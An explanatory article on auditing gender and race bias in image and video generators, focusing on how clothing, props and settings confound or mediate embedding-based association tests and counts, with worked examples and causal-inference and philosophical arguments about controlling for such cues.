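# Clothing, props and scene context as confounds in measuring gender and race bias in generated images and video

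## How bias in generated images is measured, and where clothing and setting enter

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are AI models that make a picture or short clip from a written prompt, such as "a doctor". This prompt doesn't specify the doctor's gender or race, so the model has to fill them in. Researchers run audits, which are systematic tests of many outputs, to find which groups a generator associates with which jobs, awards or traits. Two measures of the same outputs can disagree badly. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) audited OpenAI's video generator Sora in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*. Viewers saw men in more than 27 of its 30 doctor videos, yet a test on numerical representations of the videos found almost no association between doctors and men. Sun and colleagues suspect that the doctors' clothes explain the disagreement.

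### What an audit asks

Most current generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into an image, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the noise. An auditor who keeps the seed and changes one word of the prompt can see how that word affects the image. The prompt "a doctor" specifies very little, so the model fills in the face, coat, stethoscope and corridor from patterns it learned in training.

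An audit can measure who appears in generated images. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "representation bias" for cases such as a generator drawing men for "a doctor" far more often than women. It uses "stereotyping bias" for cases where a generator ties a group to roles, settings or visual cues, including clothing, that the prompt did not request. An audit can also measure how people of a requested gender are shown. The prompt "a woman doctor" will nearly always produce a woman, so, as *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) observes, there is no gender imbalance left to count. That paper defines depiction bias as the average difference between the woman's image and the man's in everything the prompt left open, such as pose, gaze, held objects and attire. The definition excludes hair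 length and facial hair because the generator uses those cues to show the requested gender.

### Counting people

Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers and found that a majority classify the people in generated images and report each group's share. A person or a program assigns each image a perceived gender or race. For example, Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion. The face-analysis program DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the images as men.

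Measuring bias from a group's share of generated images or videos requires a baseline. If 27 of 30 doctor videos (90%) show a man, the share of men is 40 percentage points above an even split. Sun and colleagues collected US workforce figures for 2024, in which 36.7% of doctors are women and 63.3% are men. Against those figures, the excess is 26.7 points. Smith and colleagues call the even split demographic parity and the workforce comparison proportional representation. The choice between them depends on what the auditor thinks a fair generator would do.

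Counting also needs one classifiable person per image. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital professions, only 68 of 15,000 images showed both a man and a woman, or nobody, and the researchers replaced them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *T2IAT* that counts can also miss subtler links between a concept and a group, so they compare whole images instead.

### Comparing embeddings

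An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents an image, and similar images have embeddings that lie close together. Auditors often use embeddings from CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own text and further from those of the other texts in the batch. Images and text therefore share one space, where a photograph of a doctor should lie near the phrase "a photo of a doctor". For video, Sun and colleagues embedded 20 frames from each five-second clip and averaged the embeddings.

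Closeness here means cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, and it equals 1 when the lists point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but these examples use two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, each list has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products cancel and the similarity is 0.

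In practice the gaps are small. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) generated images from sets of three prompts that differed only in whether they referred to a person, a woman or a man, using the same seed within each set. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the "person" images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.794 to the "woman" images and 0.808 to the "man" images. The difference was only 0.014, but the "person" images were also closer to the "man" images in the two later versions they tested.

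An association test turns such gaps into a score. For one image of a doctor, the score is its average similarity to a set of images of men minus its average similarity to a set of images of women. If the averages are 0.81 and 0.79, the score is +0.02, which means the image is slightly more similar to the images of men.

Scores of a few hundredths of a cosine are hard to interpret, so auditors divide the mean score by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores scatter, to get an effect size, d. If three doctor videos score +0.03, +0.01 and −0.01, the mean is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.02, and d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the test compares two concepts, such as career and family, the numerator is the difference between their mean scores.

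Dividing the raw difference by the standard deviation can change the result considerably. Wang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 for links with men and women and found similar raw differences, 0.026 between career and family and 0.019 between science and arts. But the effect sizes were 0.64 and 0.19, which means the science and arts scores varied more than twice as widely.

### From gender to clothing to the score

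Nothing in the arithmetic above singles out the face. A cosine between two CLIP embeddings compares everything that CLIP encodes about the two pictures, coats and corridors included. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, draw the problem as a diagram. One arrow runs directly from gender to a model's output, and this is the effect they want to measure. A second route runs from gender to some other feature of the image, such as an object or the background, and from that feature to the output. They study models that answer questions about real photographs or retrieve them, but the diagram carries over to generated images. With clothing as the feature, it reads:

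gender → clothing → label or score

Hirota and colleagues trained a classifier only on lists of the objects in each photograph, and it predicted the person's gender correctly in 71% to 81% of cases across four collections, where chance is 50%. Such a link is a spurious correlation when a measure relies on it in place of the trait it is meant to measure. For example, a program that identifies men by their neckties will do well on most photographs but misclassify a woman in a tie.

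Whether clothing is a confound or a mediator depends on the comparison, and a doctor's white coat can be either.

Suppose an auditor scores how similar videos of doctors are to plain portraits of men and women. The doctors wear coats because of their occupation, and the coats also change the similarity scores. If the auditor attributes that change to gender, the coat is a confound. A confound is a feature that varies with the thing being studied and also affects the measurement, so that its effect is mistaken for the effect of the thing being studied.

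Suppose the prompts are "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", the generator gives the man a coat and the woman a blouse, and raters then judge the man more competent. The gender word changed the clothes, which changed the rating. Clothing is therefore a mediator, a feature through which a cause has its effect, and the gap in ratings is a real consequence of the gender word. Researchers disagree about whether an audit should remove such an effect.

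### Three points of entry

Clothing, props and setting first enter the measurement when the generator draws them. Chakraborty and colleagues prompted four generators for a man and a woman in each of 20 occupations, using the same seed for both. The generators gave the men the tools of the role, such as a hose, mop or gavel, and also watches and glasses that the prompts didn't call for. They placed one male hairdresser in a barbershop. Naming an occupation can also remove a difference. In portraits with no job named, women had bare shoulders much more often than men, but the gap disappeared when they wore work clothes. Wu and colleagues similarly found that objects named in the prompt appeared in much the same way for each gender, while objects the prompt didn't mention appeared at different rates.

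Clothing can also influence the gender of the people generated. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), the objects that produced the highest shares of women were mainly clothing and accessories. Mentioning an outfit in a prompt, even to hold it constant, may therefore change who appears in the image.

The labeller or the encoder is the second place where clothing and setting can enter. CLIP learned from texts that describe anything in a picture, including clothing. When Radford and colleagues had CLIP label portraits of members of the US Congress, with a probability threshold of only 0.5%, "suit", "tie" and "necktie" went disproportionately to men, and labels about hair went more often to women. Wang and colleagues say they do not know whether CLIP's image encoder adds biases of its own to their test. Clothes can also hide the cues that human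 labellers rely on. *Beyond the Prompt* labelled its hospital images by eye and found most of them unambiguous, but surgical masks and head coverings obscured a few, which were settled by majority vote.

Clothing enters a third way, through the comparison images. An association test compares the doctors with pictures of men and women, who also wear clothes. Sun and colleagues used plain faces on a grey background, with no occupation in the prompt, so anything that marks someone as a doctor appears only in the doctor images. For their test of occupations, Wang and colleagues instead added gendered words to the occupation prompt. For each job, such as pharmacist, they compared 100 images from the neutral prompt with 100 from a masculine version and 100 from a feminine one. Applied to doctors, this design would put white coats in all three sets, so their effect should largely cancel. It would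 cancel completely only if the generator dressed male and female doctors alike, and the pairs that Chakraborty and colleagues made give reason to doubt that. A simple count avoids this problem because it uses no comparison images.

### The error can run either way

Clothing can push a score in either direction, so an auditor can't treat the result as a lower or an upper bound. Some invented numbers show how this happens, assuming for simplicity that face and clothes each add their own amount to an image's association score.

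Suppose a man's face contributes +0.03. If his coat resembles what the women in the comparison set are wearing, it might contribute −0.03. The total is then zero, and the test misses an association that any viewer can see. Now suppose a batch of doctor images has equal numbers of men and women, and their faces average out to zero. If all the doctors wear shirts and ties like the men in the comparison set, the clothes alone might contribute +0.03, and the test shows a link with men that counting the men and women would not show. A coat equally unlike both sets has no effect on the total, because the subtraction cancels it.

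Clothing can also reduce the effect size without changing the mean score. If it moves some images closer to the men's set and others closer to the women's set, the mean may stay at 0.01 while the standard deviation grows from 0.02 to 0.05. The effect size then falls from 0.5 (medium) to 0.2 (small), even though the doctors themselves are the same.

Counts have the same weakness wherever the face shows little about gender. In a set of 30 images, ten people might be visibly men, ten visibly women and ten dressed in surgical masks and gowns. A labeller who assumes from the gowns that the masked people are men will report 67% men, and one who assumes they are women will report 33%. Low bias scores therefore need as much checking as high ones, and Hirota and colleagues warn about models that appear fair only because of other features in the test images.

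### Perceived categories

An audit records the gender or race that a viewer or program assigns to a generated person based on appearance, since that person has no actual gender identity or ancestry to check the label against. Wan and colleagues accordingly take "gender" in this literature to mean perceived presentation and roles. They also hold that nobody can infer race or ethnicity from an image, although many papers use skin tone as a proxy.

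The categories are also few. Only 6 of the 36 papers in the survey went beyond two genders. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to label every image "Man" or "Woman", with no way to abstain, and to assign it one of six racial labels. A single reviewer checked the gender labels on just 50 images and agreed with 48. Sun and colleagues let their human annotators answer "Other" or "Can't answer", but their association test compares two groups at a time, which for race were European Americans and African Americans. Such results mostly leave out non-binary people and anyone whose appearance does not suggest a single category. The survey also cites criticism that current classifiers fail to represent transgender people.

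People judge gender partly from clothing, so the label "woman" on a generated doctor may partly reflect what the doctor is wearing. An auditor who wants to separate gender from clothing is therefore trying to hold constant something that helped define the gender category.

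## Deciding whether clothing is an error to remove or part of the bias

An auditor has to decide what the audit is measuring before choosing how to control for clothing, because putting everyone in the same outfit corrects an error in some audits but in others removes the bias the auditor set out to find.

### Three questions about one set of images

An auditor might measure what share of the people generated for the prompt "a manager" are men, and find, say, 70%. Clothing matters to this measurement only because it can mislead whoever labels the images, so the remedy is better labelling. Changing the prompt to "a manager in a suit" would not help, because the auditor would then be measuring the share of men among managers in suits, and naming clothes can itself change who appears.

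An auditor might instead ask how the generator shows managers when the prompt states their gender. The clothes are then part of the result. If the generator puts 80% of the male managers and 20% of the female managers in suits, that 60-percentage-point gap is a finding, and requiring suits in the prompt would force it to zero.

The auditor might instead ask how another model, such as one that screens profile photographs, scores the people in the images. Clothing is then a mediator, and the auditor has to decide whether to hold it constant.

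A low score on one question is weak evidence about the others, since a generator could draw equal numbers of male and female managers and put only the men in suits. Most studies have focused on who appears in which job. Wan and colleagues sorted the definitions of gender bias in their survey into seven kinds. Of the 32 surveyed papers that dealt with gender, 23 looked at occupations and only three looked at stereotypical objects, such as ties for men and handbags for women.

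### The suit example

To illustrate the choice, suppose a set of images shows 80% of the men and 20% of the women in suits, and everyone else in casual clothes. A rater labels 60% of the people in suits and 20% of those in casual clothes as leaders, regardless of gender.

| Images of | In a suit | In casual clothes | Called leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% |
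| Women | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% |

The overall difference is 52 − 28 = 24 points. The controlled difference, which compares men and women in the same kind of clothing, is zero for both suits and casual clothes. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and which one to use depends on where the clothes came from.

Suppose the auditor used the prompts "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", with the same seeds for both. Neither prompt mentions clothes, a job or a place. Only one word differs, so that word caused the difference in clothing, which caused the difference in ratings. Anyone who passed these images to the rater would find that it labelled women as leaders about half as often as men. The right answer is therefore 24 points, and the zero means only that clothing accounts for the whole gap.

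Now suppose the generator draws suits in every office and casual clothes in every park, regardless of gender. The auditor sets 80% of the prompts for men in offices, but only 20% of the prompts for women. The table is the same as before, but this time the auditor's sampling produced the gap. If half the prompts for each gender were set in offices, half of each group would wear suits and the rater would call 40% of each group leaders, correctly showing no gap.

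An auditor cannot tell from data on gender, clothing and ratings alone whether clothing is an error to remove or part of the bias, because the data are identical in both cases. The auditor also has to know how the images were made.

In real collections, clothing differences may come from both the auditor's sampling and the generator. Suppose that, once the auditor balances offices and parks, the generator still puts 60% of men and 40% of women in suits. The rater then calls 44% of the men and 36% of the women leaders, a gap of 8 points. Those 8 points come from the generator, and the other 16 came from the auditor's sampling. Comparing people in the same clothes would still show no gap, which would miss the generator's 8 points. The auditor should balance the settings, which the auditor chose, and leave the clothes as the generator produced them.

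### What controlling for clothing removes

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) describes a well-known case with the same structure, a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap vanished, and some departments accepted women at slightly higher rates. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. Department choice corresponds to the suit. Comparing applicants within departments treats whatever led women to the crowded departments as outside the question.

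The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have given these quantities names. Applied to the generator, they are:

- The total effect is the change in ratings when the auditor changes the gender word and lets the clothes follow. In the suit example it is 24 points.
- A controlled direct effect is the change when the auditor changes the gender word but puts everyone in one chosen outfit. Here it is zero for either outfit.
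- The natural direct effect is the change when the auditor changes the gender word but keeps the clothes that the generator would have drawn for one of the two genders. This is also zero here.

Holding a mediator fixed therefore hides any bias that operates through it. In this example, the whole effect operates through clothing, so holding clothing fixed removes all of it. Over-control is the mistake of adjusting for a mediator and then reporting the remainder as the total bias.

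The rater in the example is unusually simple, and for other raters the controlled difference can vary with clothing. Suppose a rater calls 60% of men in suits leaders, 40% of women in suits, and 20% of casually dressed people of either gender. The overall gap is 28 points, but the controlled gap is 20 points in suits and zero in casual clothes. Averaging the controlled gap over the men's wardrobe, with 80% in suits, gives 16 points, while averaging over the women's, with 20% in suits, gives 4. An auditor who reports a gap "adjusted for clothing" therefore needs to say which clothing the adjustment is based on.

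Matching can cause over-control even when the auditor uses no formula. In the original example of 100 images of men and 100 of women, pairing men with women in the same kind of clothing gives 20 pairs in suits and 20 in casual clothes. The auditor then discards the images that made the two groups different, which are the other 60 men, all in suits, and the other 60 women, all in casual clothes.

### When one group almost never wears the clothes

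Sometimes no adjustment is possible. Suppose the generator draws 1,000 images of each gender and puts 800 men but only two women in suits. The controlled gap for suits is then based on 800 ratings of men and two of women, and changing the rating of one woman moves the result by 50 points. If the generator draws no women in suits, the gap can't be calculated. Statisticians call this a failure of positivity, the requirement that every group has some chance of appearing under every condition the analyst compares.

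Statistical software may still give an estimate, because a simple regression can fill the empty cell by assuming that a suit changes the ratings of women as much as it changes those of men. But that assumption is what the auditor wanted to test. A larger sample helps only slowly. If two in every 1,000 images of women show a suit, an auditor would need about 50,000 images of women to collect 100 with suits.

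The auditor can compare only images with casual clothes, which both groups wear, and say that the result covers only those. Or the auditor can request "a woman in a suit" and measure how the rater responds. That is a valid test of the rater, but it doesn't show what people get when they type "a woman". In either case, the auditor should report, as a finding about the generator, that it almost never shows women in suits unless asked.

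### The case for treating clothing as a nuisance

Clothing looks most like an error in audits of who appears, as with the Sora doctors. If a white coat lowers the score of a visibly male doctor, the score partly measures coats, and it is a mistake to report it as an association with gender. Plain framing may not prevent this, since Sun and colleagues requested a face on a grey background even in their occupation prompts.

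The same problem affects comparisons between generators. Two generators might produce identical proportions of men and women as doctors, but one usually shows them in coats and the other in surgical scrubs. If their scores differ, an auditor could rank one as more biased because of the clothing it generates.

This argument is convincing when the occupation determines the clothes and the audit measures who appears. It is much weaker when the prompt names a gender and the clothes change with it. The gender word caused that change, so the auditor has no reason to call the clothes irrelevant.

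### The case for treating clothing as the harm

People who look at a generated image of a woman see her gender and clothing together, not her gender with clothing held constant. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that people often name a gender to break a stereotype, such as by requesting a woman engineer for a recruitment poster. If the generator produces a woman but dresses her for a different role, the poster partly fails, even though it would count as a success if only the number of women were measured. Chakraborty and colleagues also cite evidence that how well a person seems to fit a role affects how competent others think they are.

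Researchers call this a representational harm, which concerns how a system portrays a group, as distinct from an allocational harm, which concerns how it distributes jobs, loans or other resources. The suit example could involve both, because the pictures would spread a stereotype about who wears suits, and women could then lose interviews if a screening program favoured suits. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images shifted people's beliefs about how common a group really is in a role. On this view, an auditor who adjusts for clothing removes the evidence of harm.

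A difference in clothing isn't automatically unfair. Men and women dress differently in many photographs, and some users will want images that reflect this. Smith and colleagues distinguish bias, a measured difference, from fairness, which requires a stated target and, for a pass or fail verdict, a rule about how far from the target is acceptable. An auditor who measures a 60-point gap between men and women in suits would have to name a target, such as equal shares in the same job, and defend it before calling the gap unfair.

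An auditor also has to decide which cues belong to the request. Chakraborty and colleagues treat cosmetics as part of showing the requested gender, but they treat jewellery as part of the depiction, where a difference can be a bias. Another auditor could reasonably put lipstick and earrings in the same category, because the images don't determine where either belongs.

### The case that gender cannot be separated from its cues

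Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the more basic objection that there is no "sex on its own" whose effect a researcher could isolate by holding everything else fixed. They challenge modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism, so that a researcher can change one without changing the others. Direct effects depend on this assumption. To measure the direct effect of gender on ratings, for example, an auditor must be able to hold clothing fixed without changing what gender is.

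Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the objection with religion. Suppose a researcher wanted to measure the effect of being Catholic on some outcome, controlling for attendance at Sunday Mass and belief in the Pope's infallibility. Individual Catholics may skip Mass or disagree with the Pope, but these practices and beliefs help make Catholicism the religion it is. If all Catholics gave them up, the word "Catholic" would mean something else. The relation is constitutive, meaning that the features make up the category rather than result from it, just as hydrogen and oxygen make up water rather than cause it.

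The second half of their argument is about why people measure discrimination. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but this lacks the special wrong of sex discrimination because earlobes have no wider social meaning. Rejecting women is different because being a woman is tied to a pattern of expectations and treatment. An analyst who removes that pattern to find the "direct effect of sex" also removes the reason the effect was worth studying.

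Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write about admissions and predictive algorithms, but their argument also applies to suits. If wearing a suit is part of what a society means by being a man, then a rater's preference for suits is one of the ways gender affects the rating, rather than a neutral taste in clothing that happens to disadvantage women. Asking how women would score if they wore suits as often as men means asking about a society where gender is different.

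The objection is weaker against an audit of a generator than against a study of university applicants, because the auditor changes one word in a prompt rather than a person's sex, and can leave the rest of the prompt the same. The overall gap of 24 points is therefore well defined under any account of what gender is. The objection does apply to the controlled gap, especially to describing that gap as the effect of gender itself.

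### Replies from causal work on discrimination

Philosophers who defend causal tests have replied in two main ways. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, answers an earlier version of the objection, which Kohler-Hausmann published in 2018. He starts from an experiment in which researchers sent employers similar résumés with either stereotypically Black or stereotypically white names and counted the callbacks. The researchers changed a signal that reliably tracks race outside the experiment, not anyone's race.

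A category can be a social construct without being identical to its signals. Weinberger compares such a category to the authenticity of a painting. Society gives authenticity its value, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes. But a researcher can change the painting's description in the sale catalogue and see how the bids change.

Weinberger concedes that this approach works less well when there are many signals. In one example, a man and a woman attend job interviews in the same dress. The test is faulty because a dress means something different on a man, so a fair comparison would have to change the outfit along with the gender. A restaging of the 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump had a similar problem. Actors of the opposite gender copied the candidates' words and gestures, and many people in the audience reacted worse to the male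 "Clinton" than they had to the original. Some thought he smiled too much. Removing the smiles would mean changing another signal, and it is hard to know where to stop. Weinberger accepts that we can't clearly say what gender caused unless we know which signals to include.

Unlike a name on a résumé, which is a single signal, a full-length generated portrait may signal gender through hair, make-up, neckline, posture, shoes and much else. Weinberger's defence therefore supports audits that change a few identified cues better than it supports a claim to have changed "only gender".

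*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) accepts more of the objection, agreeing that nobody can change race without changing some of the features that make it up. It says race causes an outcome if changing race, by changing those features, changes the outcome. Similarly, nobody can raise a gas's temperature without changing how its molecules move, yet temperature still has effects. On this account, changing "man" to "woman" can properly include changing a suit to a blouse, and the 24 points count as an effect of gender. An auditor may also hold the suit fixed, even if it is part of gender, but should then describe the result as the effect of the remaining features, such as the face and hair.

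Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, write that researchers can test for discrimination if they state what they take race to be and what fair treatment requires in light of it. They object when researchers claim to measure the whole effect of perceived race but adjust for something those researchers themselves regard as part of perceiving race, which methodologists call a "bad control". Clothing could plausibly be a bad control, since the paper cites an experiment in which people more often categorised individuals in high-status clothes as white.

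The 2024 paper adds a problem that matching images doesn't solve. For example, prosecutors might read two files, one about a Black suspect and one about a white suspect, both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. A prosecutor may find the location expected for one suspect and surprising for the other, so giving both files the same location can introduce a new difference between them. Similarly, a suit could look ordinary on a man and remarkable on a woman. In the example of the less tidy rater, the 20-point gap among people in suits might reflect a penalty for women, a reaction to an unexpected outfit, or both, and dressing everyone identically would not separate these explanations.

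The two sides disagree about what gender and race are, but they agree that testing for discrimination requires normative judgments. Weinberger says that leaving qualifications out of a test for hiring discrimination assumes that employers may fairly consider them, which is a normative assumption. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call choosing the relevant similarity "an irreducibly normative exercise". An auditor who holds clothing constant is likewise assuming that a judge may fairly respond to clothes. That assumption may be reasonable for a hard hat on a building site, but it is harder to defend for a suit that the generator gives mainly to men.

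### Matching the control to the question

Auditors should therefore hold constant the clothing, props and scene details they chose themselves, and leave free those the generator changed in response to the gender or race word. The exception is an audit of the judge alone, where clothing is held constant to test whether the judge treats people in the same clothes alike.

| Question | Quantity to report | What to do about clothing |
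|---|---|---|
| Who appears for "a manager"? | Share of each perceived group | Leave the generator's clothes alone, and make the labels or scores depend less on them |
| How does the generator show a manager of a named gender? | Gap in depiction, such as 80% against 20% in suits | Do not control for it, because it is part of the result |
| How does a rater judge the men and women that the generator draws? | Overall gap (24 points in the example) | Balance the prompts and settings, and let the clothes vary |
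| Does a rater treat men and women in the same clothes alike? | Gap within each kind of clothing (zero in the example) | Hold it fixed, and check that both groups appear in each outfit |

The same rule applies to race. If "a Black man" and "a white man" produce different clothes under otherwise identical prompts, the difference belongs in the overall gap, but not if the auditor requested one group in offices and the other on the street. An auditor who cannot settle which question matters should report both the 24 and the zero, along with the share of each group shown in suits, which accounts for the difference between them.

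## Embedding tests: how a doctor's clothes can hide an association with men

Clothing should not change the result of an audit of who appears. It apparently did change the result of the association test that Sun and colleagues ran on Sora's videos, at least for doctors. The problem was discovered because people had also counted the men.

### From reaction times to embeddings

The test is based on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists introduced in 1998. Participants sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. Most are faster when flowers and pleasant words share a response key than when insects and pleasant words do. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly people link flowers with pleasantness.

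*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings, which represent a word by the words that tend to surround it. The Word Embedding Association Test takes two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Flowers were closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues caution that these effect sizes can't be interpreted as they would be in psychology, because the "subjects" are words, not people.

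Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, applied the same formulas to pictures, which show details that words mostly leave out, such as what a man is wearing. The test therefore depends on the assumption that a set of pictures represents the intended category and not "some other, similar-looking categories". To make this plausible, Steed and Caliskan collected several pictures for each term, chose people and objects on plain backgrounds, and excluded family photographs with unequal numbers of men and women. Their examples of confounds are lighting, background, dominant colours and placement, but not clothing.

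Wang and colleagues then applied the test to generated images. *I-CARE* (2026), a study of removing chosen concepts from image generators, uses a version that averages each subject's embeddings across seeds. Sun and colleagues extended the test to video.

### How the video test works

Sun and colleagues typed their prompts into Sora by hand, because it had no public programming interface at the time, and collected 122 sets of 30 videos. Averaging each video's frame embeddings discards the order of the frames, so the test can't measure how a person moves. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because their videos have simple backgrounds and little movement.

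Each video then gets an association score, calculated as for a single image. With E for one doctor video, A for the videos of men and B for the videos of women, it is:

s(E, A, B) = average cosine between E and the videos in A − average cosine between E and the videos in B

With 30 videos in each comparison set, a single score summarises 60 cosines.

The Video Embedding Association Test proper has two target sets, X and Y, and compares their scores:

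d = (mean score of X − mean score of Y) / standard deviation of all the scores in X and Y

For example, Sun and colleagues used videos of women as X and videos of men as Y. For A they used videos made from pleasant words, such as "love", and for B videos made from unpleasant words, such as "poison". The videos of women were closer to the pleasant videos than the videos of men were (d = 1.07). In the same test for race, videos of European Americans were closer to the pleasant videos than videos of African Americans were (d = 1.13).

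A permutation test checks whether chance could explain such a difference. It pools the videos in X and Y, splits them into two new sets of equal size, and recalculates the difference. The p-value is the share of possible splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Suppose the two videos in X score 0.03 and 0.02, and the two in Y score 0.01 and 0.00. The totals differ by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. There are six ways to divide four videos into a first and second pair, and only the real split reaches 0.04, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. The effect size of about 1.5 is nominally very large, but four videos are too few to rule out chance. Two sets of 30 allow more than 10¹⁷ splits, which is too many to try. Wang and colleagues used only 1,000 random splits in their image test.

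A small p-value doesn't rule out a confound. If every doctor wears a pale coat and the coats shift the scores, the shift is systematic, so the test will correctly give a small p-value. Steed and Caliskan checked their method for false alarms by shuffling pictures of flowers, insects and pleasant and unpleasant things 1,000 times. Only 1.2% of the shuffles gave p below 0.01, close to the 1% expected by chance. But shuffling also breaks up any systematic visual difference between the sets, so this check could not have detected one. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) ran the image test on an untrained network with random settings, and some categories still gave significant "biases". These can only have come from chance or from simple visual differences between the sets of pictures.

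"Doctor" has no natural opposite to serve as Y, so for occupations Sun and colleagues use a single-target version, the mean of the scores in X divided by their standard deviation. They describe this effect size in words and say they test its significance by permuting the elements of X. Reordering a set doesn't change its total, so they presumably shuffle something else, such as which comparison videos count as men and which as women.

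The single-target d can grow without limit, whereas the two-target d cannot exceed 2.0. If 30 doctor videos all scored between 0.009 and 0.011, they would barely lean towards men, but d would be about 10 or more because the videos hardly differ from one another. The word test avoids this problem for single words by dividing by the spread of the word's similarities to the attribute words, so the similarity of the targets to one another doesn't affect the result.

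### What the raters saw and the test missed

The video test passed some easy checks. Flowers were closer than insects to the pleasant videos (d = 1.54), much as they were for words. For ten themes, such as lakes, rainbows, war and rubbish dumps, effect sizes correlated at 0.91 with how pleasant people had found photographs of those themes. However, Sun and colleagues picked the themes from the two ends of the pleasantness scale, so any test that separates very pleasant scenes from very unpleasant ones would do well. The individual effect sizes look less dependable. People gave war and tumours almost identical ratings (1.39 and 1.40), but their effect sizes were −0.93 and −0.23.

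The embedding test gave plainly wrong results for three occupations. Raters counted more than 27 men in the 30 videos for each of doctors, engineers and software developers, yet the main text reports only small to medium effect sizes (d) for these jobs, between 0 and 0.5. An appendix gives d for doctors as −0.04, which is outside that range, and the paper does not explain the mismatch. The mismatch matters little in practice, since with only 30 videos sampling error could move d by roughly 0.36 in either direction, but it means the main text slightly understates the failure.

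If every video of a man scored +1 and every video of a woman scored −1, 27 men and three women would give a mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of about 0.61, and a d of about 1.3. Real scores are noisier, but a test that tracked gender well should still have given a d much closer to 1.3 than to zero.

Sun and colleagues also report that the test's results matched the raters' judgments on direction for occupations and awards with significant effects. Limiting the comparison to significant effects leaves out the error that matters here, where the test wrongly finds no effect for a job.

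### Comparing doctors with doctors

Sun and colleagues suspected that the plain comparison videos had caused the near-zero effect size for doctors (−0.04). They made new comparison sets by asking Sora for "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", with the rest of the prompt unchanged. With these sets, the effect size rose to more than 0.8 (p < 0.01).

A toy example shows how clothes could produce this result. Two numbers describe each video. The first is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and the second is 1 for pale clothing and −1 for dark. In the plain comparison set, the men wear dark clothes, (1, −1), and the women wear pale ones, (−1, 1). The doctor is a man in a white coat, (1, 1).

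Multiplying the doctor's entries by the corresponding entries for the men and adding the products gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The same calculation for the women gives 1 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 0. The doctor matches the men in gender and the women in clothing, and the two cancel, so his score is zero even though he is obviously a man.

If we replace the plain sets with male doctors, (1, 1), and female doctors, (−1, 1), the doctor's cosine with the male doctors is 1, because the lists are identical, and his cosine with the female doctors is 0. His score rises to 1, although his own list hasn't changed.

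The white coat alone can't hide the doctor's association with men. The doctor is (1, 1) throughout the table, and only the comparison groups' clothes change.

| Men in the comparison set | Women in the comparison set | Cosine with men | Cosine with women | Doctor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothes (1, −1) | Pale clothes (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark clothes (1, −1) | Dark clothes (−1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
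| Pale clothes (1, 1) | Pale clothes (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pale clothes (1, 1) | Dark clothes (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |

When the comparison men and women dress alike, the score is 1, whether or not they dress like doctors. The coat cancels the gender signal only when the comparison women dress more like doctors than the comparison men do. If c, m and w are the clothing entries for the doctor, the men and the women, the score in this example is 1 + c(m − w)/2, so the doctor's clothes affect it only when m and w differ.

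A very conspicuous coat lengthens the doctor's embedding vector, and because a cosine divides by length, his other features count for less. With gender as the first coordinate and clothing as the second, and comparison groups that have no clothing signal, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a doctor at (1, 1) scores 1.41 and a doctor at (1, 3) scores 0.63. This can shrink a score but can't reduce it to zero or reverse it. It also changes d little if the scores of all the doctor videos shrink by a similar factor, because the mean and the standard deviation then fall together.

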